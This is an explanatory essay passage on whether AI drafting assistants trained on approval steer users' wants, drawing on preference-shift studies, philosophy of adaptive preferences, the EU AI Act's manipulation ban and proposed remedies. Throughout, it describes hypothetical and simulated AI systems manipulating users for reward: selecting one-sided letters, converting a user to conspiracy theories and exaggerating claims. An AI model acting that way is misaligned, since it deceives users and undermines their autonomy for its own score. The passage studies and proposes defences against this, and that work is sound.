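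To show that an assistant has learned to make people easier to please, researchers would need to establish that its users' wants changed, that the new wants were easier for it to satisfy, and that training on approval caused the change. The studies with real users recorded ratings, reactions or transcripts, but not what people wanted before and afterwards. The studies in which training clearly caused the influence used simulated users, whose susceptibility the researchers had designed. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research that found incentives to influence users in recommender systems, including the 2022 paper by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues. There may be no published experiment that establishes all three with real people and a drafting assistant.

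*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a measure that could help with the first. It compares the preferences a person would be expected to have under a system's policy π with those expected under a baseline policy π₀, then adds up the differences over time:

Σₜ d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at step t, and d is the distance between two sets of preferences. The measure captures how far preferences have moved but not in which direction. It would give the same value to an assistant that made the resident fussier as to one that made her easier to please, if both moved her preferences equally far.

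An experiment could measure the direction in which assistants shift users' preferences. Researchers could train two assistants from the same starting model, rewarding one for approval of each draft and the other for total approval over several weeks. They would randomly assign people to use one or the other for two months. Everyone would then judge the same set of letters written by the starting model, some of a kind it writes well and some of a kind it writes badly, and choose which kind they wanted for a real letter of their own.

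If people who had used the assistant trained over weeks were more likely to approve letters and to choose the kind the model writes well, that would be good evidence that it had steered them towards wants that are easier to satisfy. Showing everyone the same letters would prevent better drafting from being mistaken for a change in taste. The researchers would also have to follow people who stopped using their assistant. Otherwise, an assistant that drove away its most demanding users would seem to have made the rest easier to please.

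So far, the results from real users fit the simpler explanation that training finds what people already like, including agreement and warmth, and supplies more of it. That is probably easier than changing what they like. Voters on Chatbot Arena became pickier over 16 months, and this is the only long-term trend in this evidence on whether people become more or less demanding. However, no single assistant had the chance to adapt those voters to its own drafts.

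## When a change in wants brought about by drafts is acceptable

Even if researchers showed that drafts had changed what people want, some of those changes could be welcome. The resident who reads about her father's carer and turns against the cycle lane seems to have gained something. If she instead came to support the lane because she saw only letters in favour of it, the change seems less acceptable, though she might be just as pleased with it.

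### Satisfaction afterwards

An obvious test is to ask people afterwards whether they are happy with what they now want. The assistant that Carroll and colleagues describe passes that test, because Alice ended up content with her fast food.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses a similar difficulty with nudges, which are ways of presenting options that influence people's choices without removing any options. He and the economist Richard Thaler argue that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) explains that this criterion works well when people already want something. For example, a professor who has long meant to join her university's pension plan is glad to be enrolled automatically. The criterion also works for people who know they have a problem with self-control, as 70% of the roughly 200 people in Sunstein's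 informal survey said they did. Alice is one of these people, because she asked for help against her own later requests, and her assistant failed her by the standard of what she wanted in advance.

The criterion gives less guidance when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines a patient, Thomas, who is unsure whether to have an operation. If his doctor recommends it, stressing how much he could lose without it, he agrees. If the doctor instead advises against it, stressing how much he could lose by having it, he agrees with that too. Either way, he will think he is better off. Likewise, the resident could come to support the lane after three letters in favor, or oppose it after three against, and be equally glad of her view in both cases.

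Sunstein accepts that the criterion gives no single answer here, but says it still excludes some outcomes. If a company rearranges its cafeteria so that an employee picks salad, and she dislikes the salad, the nudge has failed. Drafts that people regret sending would fail in the same way. To choose among the outcomes people would be happy with, he suggests studying their welfare directly or finding out what informed people typically choose.

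Sugden replies that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of their criterion. As Sunstein describes them, one covers people with self-control problems, and the other assumes that people have "latent" preferences that their mistakes keep them from satisfying. Neither interpretation helps much with the resident's case if she isn't struggling with temptation and had no latent preference about the lane.

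### Wanting what is easy to get

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after it and wrote about adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have scaled back, without noticing, to fit what they can easily have. Elster criticized the idea that a society does well when it satisfies people's wants, because by that standard it could do well by leaving people with so few options that they stopped wanting more.

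The user who wanted distinctive letters but now wants the bland ones the assistant writes easily may have an adaptive preference, like the fox who stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach. His situation is worse than the fox's in one respect. Nobody put the grapes out of reach to change the fox's taste, but the assistant determines which letters the user can choose from and may receive more approval once his taste has changed.

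Elster distinguished adaptation from deliberate self-change, which he called character planning. A person who can't have something may set out to want it less, as the Stoics recommended. She chooses this change knowingly, whereas adaptation happens without her choosing or noticing it. If Alice had decided that worrying was doing her more harm than fast food, and had asked her assistant to help her stop worrying, she could have ended up with the same diet and the same contentment, but she would have chosen the change herself.

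He also distinguished adaptation from learning. If someone's taste has merely adapted, it should change back when the missing option returns, but a taste learned from experience of both options should last. Researchers could test the letter-writer by giving him an assistant that writes distinctive letters well. If he went straight back to them, he had probably adapted to the bland ones. If he still preferred bland letters, the result would be harder to interpret, because he might have learned something or just formed a habit.

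Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that they differ from the fox's kind in whether the person endorses them. Suppose a pianist who can't make a living from concerts comes to love teaching. It would be strange to tell her that this love is a mistake because her options shaped it. Everyone adapts to their talents, their age and the place they live, so if adaptation always made a want bad, most people's wants would be bad.

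Bruckner's test is harder to apply to Alice, who would presumably endorse her new contentment if asked. Her endorsement would count for more if she knew how she had come to feel that way.

### Whose judgement should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give a system when its user's scores can change. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the user does the scoring.

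Under initial reward, the system goes by what the user wanted at the start. This appears to remove any reason for it to change what she wants, and it might have protected Alice. But it can cause what the researchers call lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning his preferences every so often might not help, because he could ask to stay as he is.

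Initial reward can also push people away from their original wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to start. Once he is a poet, he hates it and would score each further step −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still acts on his original ambition.

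Two objectives judge a system by what people want in the present. Real-time reward follows people's wants as they change, but it also favours converting Bob to conspiracy theories. Myopic reward counts only the next step, so the system gains nothing from later effects. However, some influence earns reward immediately. A misleading headline may get a click today and lose the reader's trust tomorrow, and a myopic system would ignore that loss. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

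Final reward judges outcomes by what the person wants at the end. People often judge things better in hindsight, but this objective ignores what they wanted earlier. Even over a single step, it favors converting Bob, which scores 100 by the converted Bob's wants, over leaving him alone, which scores 10 by his original wants. Carroll and colleagues think that the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, because people rate answers after reading them. By then, flattery or an authoritative tone may already have influenced their judgment.

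Another possibility is to judge the system by the wants the user would have had without it. Natural shifts reward does this at every step, which lets people's wants develop and so reduces the risk of lock-in. It doesn't help Derek, though, because without the assistant he would have gone on dreaming of poetry and would approve of the push. A stricter version, constrained real-time reward, permits only policies that let people's wants develop as they would have anyway. Such a policy can't steer the resident, but it also can't show her the line about the carer if reading it would change her mind.

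Designers could also privilege one version of the user, such as the person she would be with full information and no biases. This would be hard to improve on if they chose well, but nobody can ask that ideal person what she wants, and choosing a less ideal version means taking sides between the versions that exist. Privileging a version also doesn't preserve it, since an assistant that privileges the ambitious Derek turns him into the unhappy Derek.

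The last objective gives every possible self a veto. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the system could bring about would judge it at least as good as doing nothing. Write V(π, θ) for the total score that someone in cognitive state θ would expect to give policy π, and π₀ for the policy of doing nothing. The condition is

V(π, θ) ≥ V(π₀, θ) for every θ

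Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one self without being worse for another. This objective, called ParetoUD, allows influence that every self would welcome, which matters for teaching or therapy, where changing people may be the purpose.

One self can too easily block every policy. The following invented scores show how the resident might rate two policies compared with having no assistant, depending on what she ends up believing.

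| What the resident ends up believing | Three supporting letters | A balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| The lane is a bad idea | −6 | 3 |
| The lane is a good idea | 5 | 4 |
| People should write their own letters | −8 | −5 |

If only the first two beliefs are possible, the balanced set passes and the three supporting letters fail. But if using the assistant could also lead her to the third belief, both policies fail, and the system may do nothing. Doing nothing is also the only policy that passes in the conspiracy example.

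The next table gives the best policy for Bob and Derek under each objective, assuming Bob starts in his natural state and the system runs for more than two steps.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Earlier self | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Real-time reward | Present self | Converted | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | Present self, next step only | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
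| Final reward | Later self | Converted | Pushed until the last step |
| Natural shifts reward | Self without the system | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Present self, with no influence allowed | Left alone | Left alone |
| Privileged reward | Whichever self the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self | Left alone | Left alone |

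Only the two most cautious objectives ensure that the AI leaves both men alone whatever the designers choose. The example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa, weakens the case for them. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. Once energised, she scores being left alone −100 and a nudge 100.

The scores in Diana's case are identical to those in Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, although some would say she is entitled to her rest, and far fewer would want a system to convert Bob. But a rule based only on the scores and how they change must treat the two cases the same way. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right behaviour. Designers would need to know more about what the influence is and how it works.

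### How the change came about

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate changes nor prevent the legitimate ones. On this view, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, regardless of which values result.

Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and listens attentively for weeks until he begins to hear it. The other joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Only the second change seems objectionable. According to Ammann, this is because the first person directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Someone who becomes a jazz fan through video recommendations falls in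 between. Ammann offers this explanation as a starting point, not a complete account.

The resident's case illustrates more specific tests that follow from this idea. Suppose she was undecided, saw three supporting letters out of fifty, and now supports the lane. The proposer chose those three because it writes supporting letters better than opposing ones. One letter argues that the lane would shorten the crossing outside the school.

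The influence was at best half open, because the resident could see that all three letters supported the lane, but not that the proposer had also written twenty opposing letters or why it withheld them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes a similar legal standard, under which an informed decision includes understanding the AI's influence. Disclosure may not be enough, however, since warnings did not help in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

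One test is whether the influence worked through reasons. The shorter crossing is a reason to support the lane, and the resident can check whether it is true. The letter's polish and the fact that it was ready to send are not reasons to support the lane. Each letter could pass this test and the set could still fail it, because she weighed the arguments for only one side. Showing her equally good opposing letters would help. If she was responding to reasons, strong opposing reasons should weaken her support. If her support didn't weaken at all, she might be defending the position because she had already sent it to the council. This test can be too strict, since the man who learned to love jazz did so by listening, not through argument. Failing it is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove that a change was illegitimate.

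The resident could have resisted in principle, since she was free to reject the letters, edit them or ask for one on the other side. In practice, she would first have had to notice the slant, and many people in the co-writing experiments did not. Resisting would have been even harder for a resident who was tired and struggled to write.

One test is whether she would endorse the change once she knew how it happened. Someone could tell her about the fifty letters and why she saw those three. If she said she would have wanted to see the other side, the change would fail the test. But if she didn't mind, her answer would be weaker evidence, because the letters may also have shaped that answer. Sunstein raises the same worry with the end of George Orwell's *1984*, in which the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

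Asking her before she sees any letters avoids this problem. She would probably refuse an assistant that shows whichever side it writes best. She might gladly accept one that looks for considerations she has missed, and the line about the carer would then pass this test. Still, people sometimes reject in advance an influence they later have good reason to value. Sunstein describes a man who liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off, and who now can't imagine why anyone would do it. He might well have declined the warnings if asked beforehand.

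Agreement both before and after the change, from someone who knows how the influence works, is therefore much stronger evidence than either alone. The resident's change of mind does badly on openness and probably on advance agreement, but better on reasons and on her freedom to refuse. She could fairly complain about how the proposer chose her letters, even if the lane turned out to be a good idea.

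### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including some forms of manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, set out four conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
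2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

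The second and third conditions resemble the tests of openness and resistance, but the fourth also requires a bad outcome. Satisfaction afterwards is not among the conditions, so Alice's being satisfied wouldn't by itself excuse her assistant.

The ban is broad in some respects. According to the Commission, it covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, for example because their training data contained many manipulative techniques. A slant that arose from training on approval would therefore not be exempt just because nobody chose it. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. A lawyer might argue that showing three letters out of fifty does this. The company could reply that the resident was never shown the other letters, so she could not have overlooked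 them.

A slightly slanted draft meets the remaining conditions less easily. If the letters changed only the resident's opinion, they haven't yet distorted her behaviour. Sending a letter is behaviour, but she might have sent a supporting letter anyway. An experiment can show that drafts shifted a group on average without showing which members would have decided differently without them.

The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. Recital 29 of the Act, which explains the ban, refers in particular to sufficiently important adverse effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. A letter about parking would rarely have such effects, but drafts that manipulated an anxious user into giving away her savings might. The recital also says that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful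 manipulation. The European Commission adds that regulators should interpret the ban narrowly because breaking it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Regulators have given companies little further guidance through enforcement. The ban became enforceable in August 2025, but about a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. Legislators have since added bans to the article. According to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), they cover systems that generate or manipulate certain realistic images and video, so they don't seem to apply to slanted text.

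The Oxford Internet Institute says that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, don't directly address the subtle ways AI can shape opinions through drafting and editing. The recital might give regulators a basis to act, because it includes harms that "may be accumulated over time". A slant too small to harm any one user could still shift a town's opinion of a cycle lane. But a regulator would have to trace that shift to the drafts and show that it was a significant harm, which would be difficult if many residents were pleased with the result.

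## Whether steering can be removed without making drafts useless

Designers could try to reduce steering by changing the interface, changing what the system learns to maximise, or auditing its effects on users. Optimists think these measures would remove most of the steering, because much of it comes from avoidable decisions, such as showing three draft letters that all argue the same side. Sceptics reply that drafts are useful partly because they give people ideas they didn't have, and that giving people new ideas always influences them.

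In the resident's case, a good remedy would remove the slant towards the cycle lane but keep the line that reminds her of her father's carer.

### Asking for the user's own ideas first

An assistant could ask the resident for a few notes before showing her a draft. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar rule on 60 people, who listed ideas supporting a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The others could use it only after saving three ideas of their own.

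People who began alone produced more ideas, and their ideas overlapped less with the model's. They also gave higher average ratings for autonomy (4.40 against 3.42) and ownership (4.99 against 3.97). They took longer on average (711 seconds against 575), but times varied so much that this gap could easily be due to chance. Having to come up with three ideas before seeing any of the model's may explain some of the extra ideas.

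The experiment doesn't show whether notes protect opinions, because the researchers chose the claim that everyone had to support. Other evidence is discouraging. Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded people's attitudes weeks in advance, and those people still moved towards the assistant's side. Most writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues preferred the AI's paragraph although they had just written their own. Fresh notes might still help by giving people something to compare the draft with. A direct test would randomly assign people to write notes or not before using a slanted assistant, then measure their attitudes.

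Writing notes takes effort, especially for people who struggle to write and so gain most from drafts. Notes can also hold the user to a first impression. If the resident noted only that the lane would be safer for children, an assistant that followed her notes would probably never mention the carer.

### Showing drafts with different aims, or waiting to be asked

The proposer could show the resident one letter supporting the lane, one opposing it and one asking the council to wait. Similarly, for suggestions that appear as people type, Bhat and colleagues recommend offering alternatives and showing how each would change the surrounding text, because a single polished suggestion can feel like the default. They didn't test this, and there may be no published experiment on whether offering drafts with different aims reduces shifts in opinion.

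This remedy directly addresses one-sided selection, but it gives people more to read. Three 200-word letters take about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and a resident who already opposed the lane would spend most of that time on letters she would never send. The assistant could avoid this by varying the aims only when a request doesn't show which side the user is on. Designers would still have to decide which aims to include, and the three letters might all omit what the resident wants, such as a loading bay outside her father's house.

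Another option, which Bhat and colleagues propose, is to show suggestions in the text only once the writer's direction is clear, and to move any that might change her topic or stance to a sidebar. For short posts, this would probably add little time, since the assistant saved people little time in the sessions Bhat and colleagues analysed. Someone who needs a whole letter could lose more time.

Writers want different things from AI at different moments. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) quotes one participant who found that suggestions helped them think of what else to say, and another who feared that the AI would influence their argument too much. A third wanted the AI to help with brainstorming but "stay quiet" while they wrote down their own ideas.

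There may be no published test of whether giving suggestions only on request protects users' opinions. Researchers could adapt the design of *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), a randomised experiment in which 502 people generated ideas under one of several arrangements, including leading the model, letting it lead and working without a model. But waiting for a request wouldn't help the resident, because she asked for a letter. The heavy users in the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues also chose to use the model, and they still reported a loss of voice.

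### Marking influence as people write

Warnings before or after writing did not protect people in the co-writing experiments, but a mark beside the text might work better. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an interface that shows people, as they write, how similar their text is to the AI's. In their earlier experiment with 47 people, participants who saw a complete AI answer wrote text closer to it in wording and sentiment. Four students then tried the interface while thinking aloud. It seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing, but a study this small can't show whether such marks change opinions.

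Similarity between the draft and the resident's final letter is also a poor guide to slant. It would be high if the draft matched exactly what she already believed. If she rejected the draft and spent an hour rebutting it in her own words, similarity would be low even though the draft had determined her topic.

A more useful mark might show her that all three letters support the lane and that the assistant also wrote twenty opposing ones. Enke's reminder about hidden numbers worked, which gives some reason to hope that this mark would work better than a general warning. But a classifier would have to label each draft's side correctly, and the mark would interrupt people who already knew what they wanted to say. It would also fail if training had made the model unlikely to write opposing letters, because there would be none to count.

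### Scoring drafts by the user's original opinions

None of these interface changes removes the incentive to steer that comes from rewarding approval over many rounds. In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), Carey and colleagues favour changing the objective for social media. The system would earn reward for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks, so changing those opinions could not raise its score.

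The user who wanted distinctive letters at first approves 60% of distinctive drafts and 30% of bland ones. Changing his taste to favor bland letters got the assistant 8.20 approvals over ten rounds, compared with 6.00 for leaving his taste alone. If the drafts were judged by his original taste, ten bland letters would score 10 × 0.30 = 3.00 and ten distinctive ones would score 6.00. The assistant would therefore learn to write distinctive letters, giving up the 2.20 extra approvals that depended on changing his taste.

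The predictions must not include the effects of influence. If the model of his opinions were trained on people who had already read several bland letters, it would predict more approval for the next one, and the incentive to steer him would return. *Discovering Agents* (2022) raises this problem for models built from past clicks and describes such models as common in practice. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* suggests training the predictor on people who have each seen only one post. A drafting assistant that followed this advice would be safer but would have less information about each user's taste.

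Another difficulty is that the resident may have no original opinion of the lane to model. If the model treated her as indifferent, letters for and against the lane would score equally. The assistant would gain nothing by changing her view, but its letters could still change it as a side effect. *Agent Incentives* (2021) also acknowledges that such side effects are possible.

### Ignoring reward that comes through changed wants

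Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this approach. They call part of a system's surroundings delicate if designers can't easily specify a reward for it and deliberate interference could easily do harm. A user's political beliefs might be an example. Their method scores each action as though the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action:

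score of a = U(a, Z_ā)

a is the draft being evaluated, ā is the default (such as showing nothing), Z_ā is what the user would have wanted after the default, and U is the total reward. A draft still gets credit for being clear or saving time, but not for approval gained by changing what the user wants. The objective is called path-specific because it counts only some of the causal paths from action to reward.

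The researchers illustrate this with a program trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the program can push him into the river. Ordinary training favours pushing him. The path-specific objective scores the short way as though he were still blocking it, so pushing him gains nothing and the program goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the program takes the short way. Similarly, an assistant could write bland letters for someone who had come to like them for other reasons, but it would have had no incentive to change his taste.

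Designers have to estimate how users' wants would have developed by default. They could simulate a system they trust, apply a rule about how wants usually change, or freeze wants at their starting point, as scoring by original opinions does. Freezing is the simplest option, but it ignores anything the user later learns.

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. Readers' interests drifted more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Krueger and colleagues had instead proposed moving each recommender to a new set of users at every step, so that it would benefit less from changes it had caused. In the new tests, this slowed the drift at first but also made the recommenders more accurate, which eventually led to more drift.

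Even random recommendations changed the simulated readers somewhat, because the simulation made them more interested in whatever they saw. The method is therefore safe only if wants are what the researchers call stable, meaning that influence nobody is trying to exert is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are influenced by others in many different directions. An undecided resident with a single assistant seems less protected. In the co-writing experiments, slanted suggestions changed people's minds even though the models had no incentive to do so, which supports the sceptics. Removing the incentive should stop training from rewarding changes in wants, but it doesn't make drafts neutral.

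The method is also hard to test on real people. Experiments alone can't measure the effects it needs beyond a single step. Designers would have to know how the resident would respond over several weeks if she read the drafts but her wants developed as though she hadn't. Nobody can put her in that position, so designers would have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

### Penalising predicted shifts

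In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed predicting how a recommender would change users before releasing it. They trained a model on records of what past users had seen and chosen, then used it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new system. They also changed the objective so that each chosen item x earned

u_now · x + u_start · x + u_natural · x

Each u stands for a set of preferences, and u · x is the value of item x to someone with those preferences. The three sets are the user's current preferences, her initial ones, and those she would have had after seeing random recommendations. An item that fits only her current preferences therefore scores lower than one that fits all three.

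The researchers tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs. The published totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| What the system was trained for | Value by present preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
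| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term engagement, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Training for long-term engagement gave users items that they valued at the time but would have found slightly worse than worthless at the start. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The third system's higher total is not surprising, because it was trained to maximise that total. The fall in engagement is more informative because it shows how much engagement is lost by protecting users, though only in a simulation designed so that the long-term system would shift their preferences.

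The predictions were least reliable for the harmful, unpenalised system, where accuracy mattered most. When the researchers trained systems entirely inside their learned model of users, that model estimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. For the penalised system, it estimated 15.15 against a true 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly but overestimated the unpenalised system so much that a company that approved any system above a fixed score could have approved it.

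The penalty also applies to good changes. Suppose the line about the carer gave the resident a concern she didn't have at the start and wouldn't have developed from random letters. The objective would then give the assistant less credit for letters that addressed that concern. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalise some safe systems.

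### Shortening the horizon

A simpler remedy is to reward the system over fewer rounds. Carroll and colleagues (2024) identify three effects of doing this. A system rewarded over five rounds can't learn during training to carry out influence that takes ten. It also has less time to make up for the reward it loses while changing someone. Finally, the shorter period leaves out later losses, such as the trust that a site loses by using clickbait.

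Drafts could have the same problem. Suppose the resident approves 70% of accurate letters and 80% of letters that exaggerate the benefits of the lane, but after one exaggerated letter she discovers the error and approves only 50% of later letters, accurate or not. An assistant that counts only one round will exaggerate. Over two rounds, exaggerating first gets an average of 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.30 approvals, while writing two accurate letters gets 1.40. An assistant that plans two rounds ahead before each letter will therefore write an accurate one every time.

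Shifting the user who wanted distinctive letters became worthwhile only at a horizon of four rounds. A horizon of two or three would avoid both problems, but only because of the numbers in these examples. If the resident took five rounds to discover the exaggeration, no single horizon would avoid both. A short horizon would also prevent the assistant from learning to do useful things whose benefits take time to appear, such as teaching someone a difficult idea. And it wouldn't stop a company from choosing, among several versions, the one whose users had become easiest to please.

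### Auditing with random drafts

A company could audit how its drafts affect people by randomly assigning users to three groups for several weeks. One group would get no drafts, another would get drafts picked at random from the candidates, and the third would get the company's usual selection. All users would later face the same real choice, and comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of selection. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a similar baseline in 2022, but with simulated users.

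Choosing drafts at random can't reveal a slant in the model itself. If the model rarely writes opposing letters, a random choice will lean the same way as a deliberate one. Comparing users who get drafts with users who don't would capture the effect of this slant, but also every other effect of the drafts, including that of the line about the carer.

A large company could detect small shifts. Suppose it gave random drafts to 10,000 people, about half of whom later donated to a cycling group. Compared with a much larger group of ordinary users, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 percentage points at the 5% significance level. Effects limited to a few users are harder to detect. If selection moved only 2% of users by 20 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the audit would need about 61,000 people in each group, unless the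 auditors knew in advance whom to examine.

Drafts may also influence held-out users indirectly. A resident who gets no drafts can still read her neighbours' AI-written letters, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Assigning whole towns to each group would reduce this problem but would require many towns. Some held-out users would probably switch to another company's assistant.

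The audit's main drawback is that some people get less helpful drafts. If users approved 40% of random drafts instead of the usual 60%, 10,000 people who each asked for ten would approve 20,000 fewer. The company could spread this loss across more people by moving them in and out of the groups, but any lasting change in what they want would carry over from one group to the next and blur the comparison. People would also have to consent to having their choices recorded and linked to their drafts.

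Audits could also help settle the disagreement about design. A company could turn on one remedy, such as the penalty on predicted shifts, for a random half of its users, then compare the two halves on how much their choices shifted and how useful they found the drafts. Optimists would expect the remedy to reduce the shift with little loss of usefulness, while sceptics would expect usefulness to fall along with the shift.
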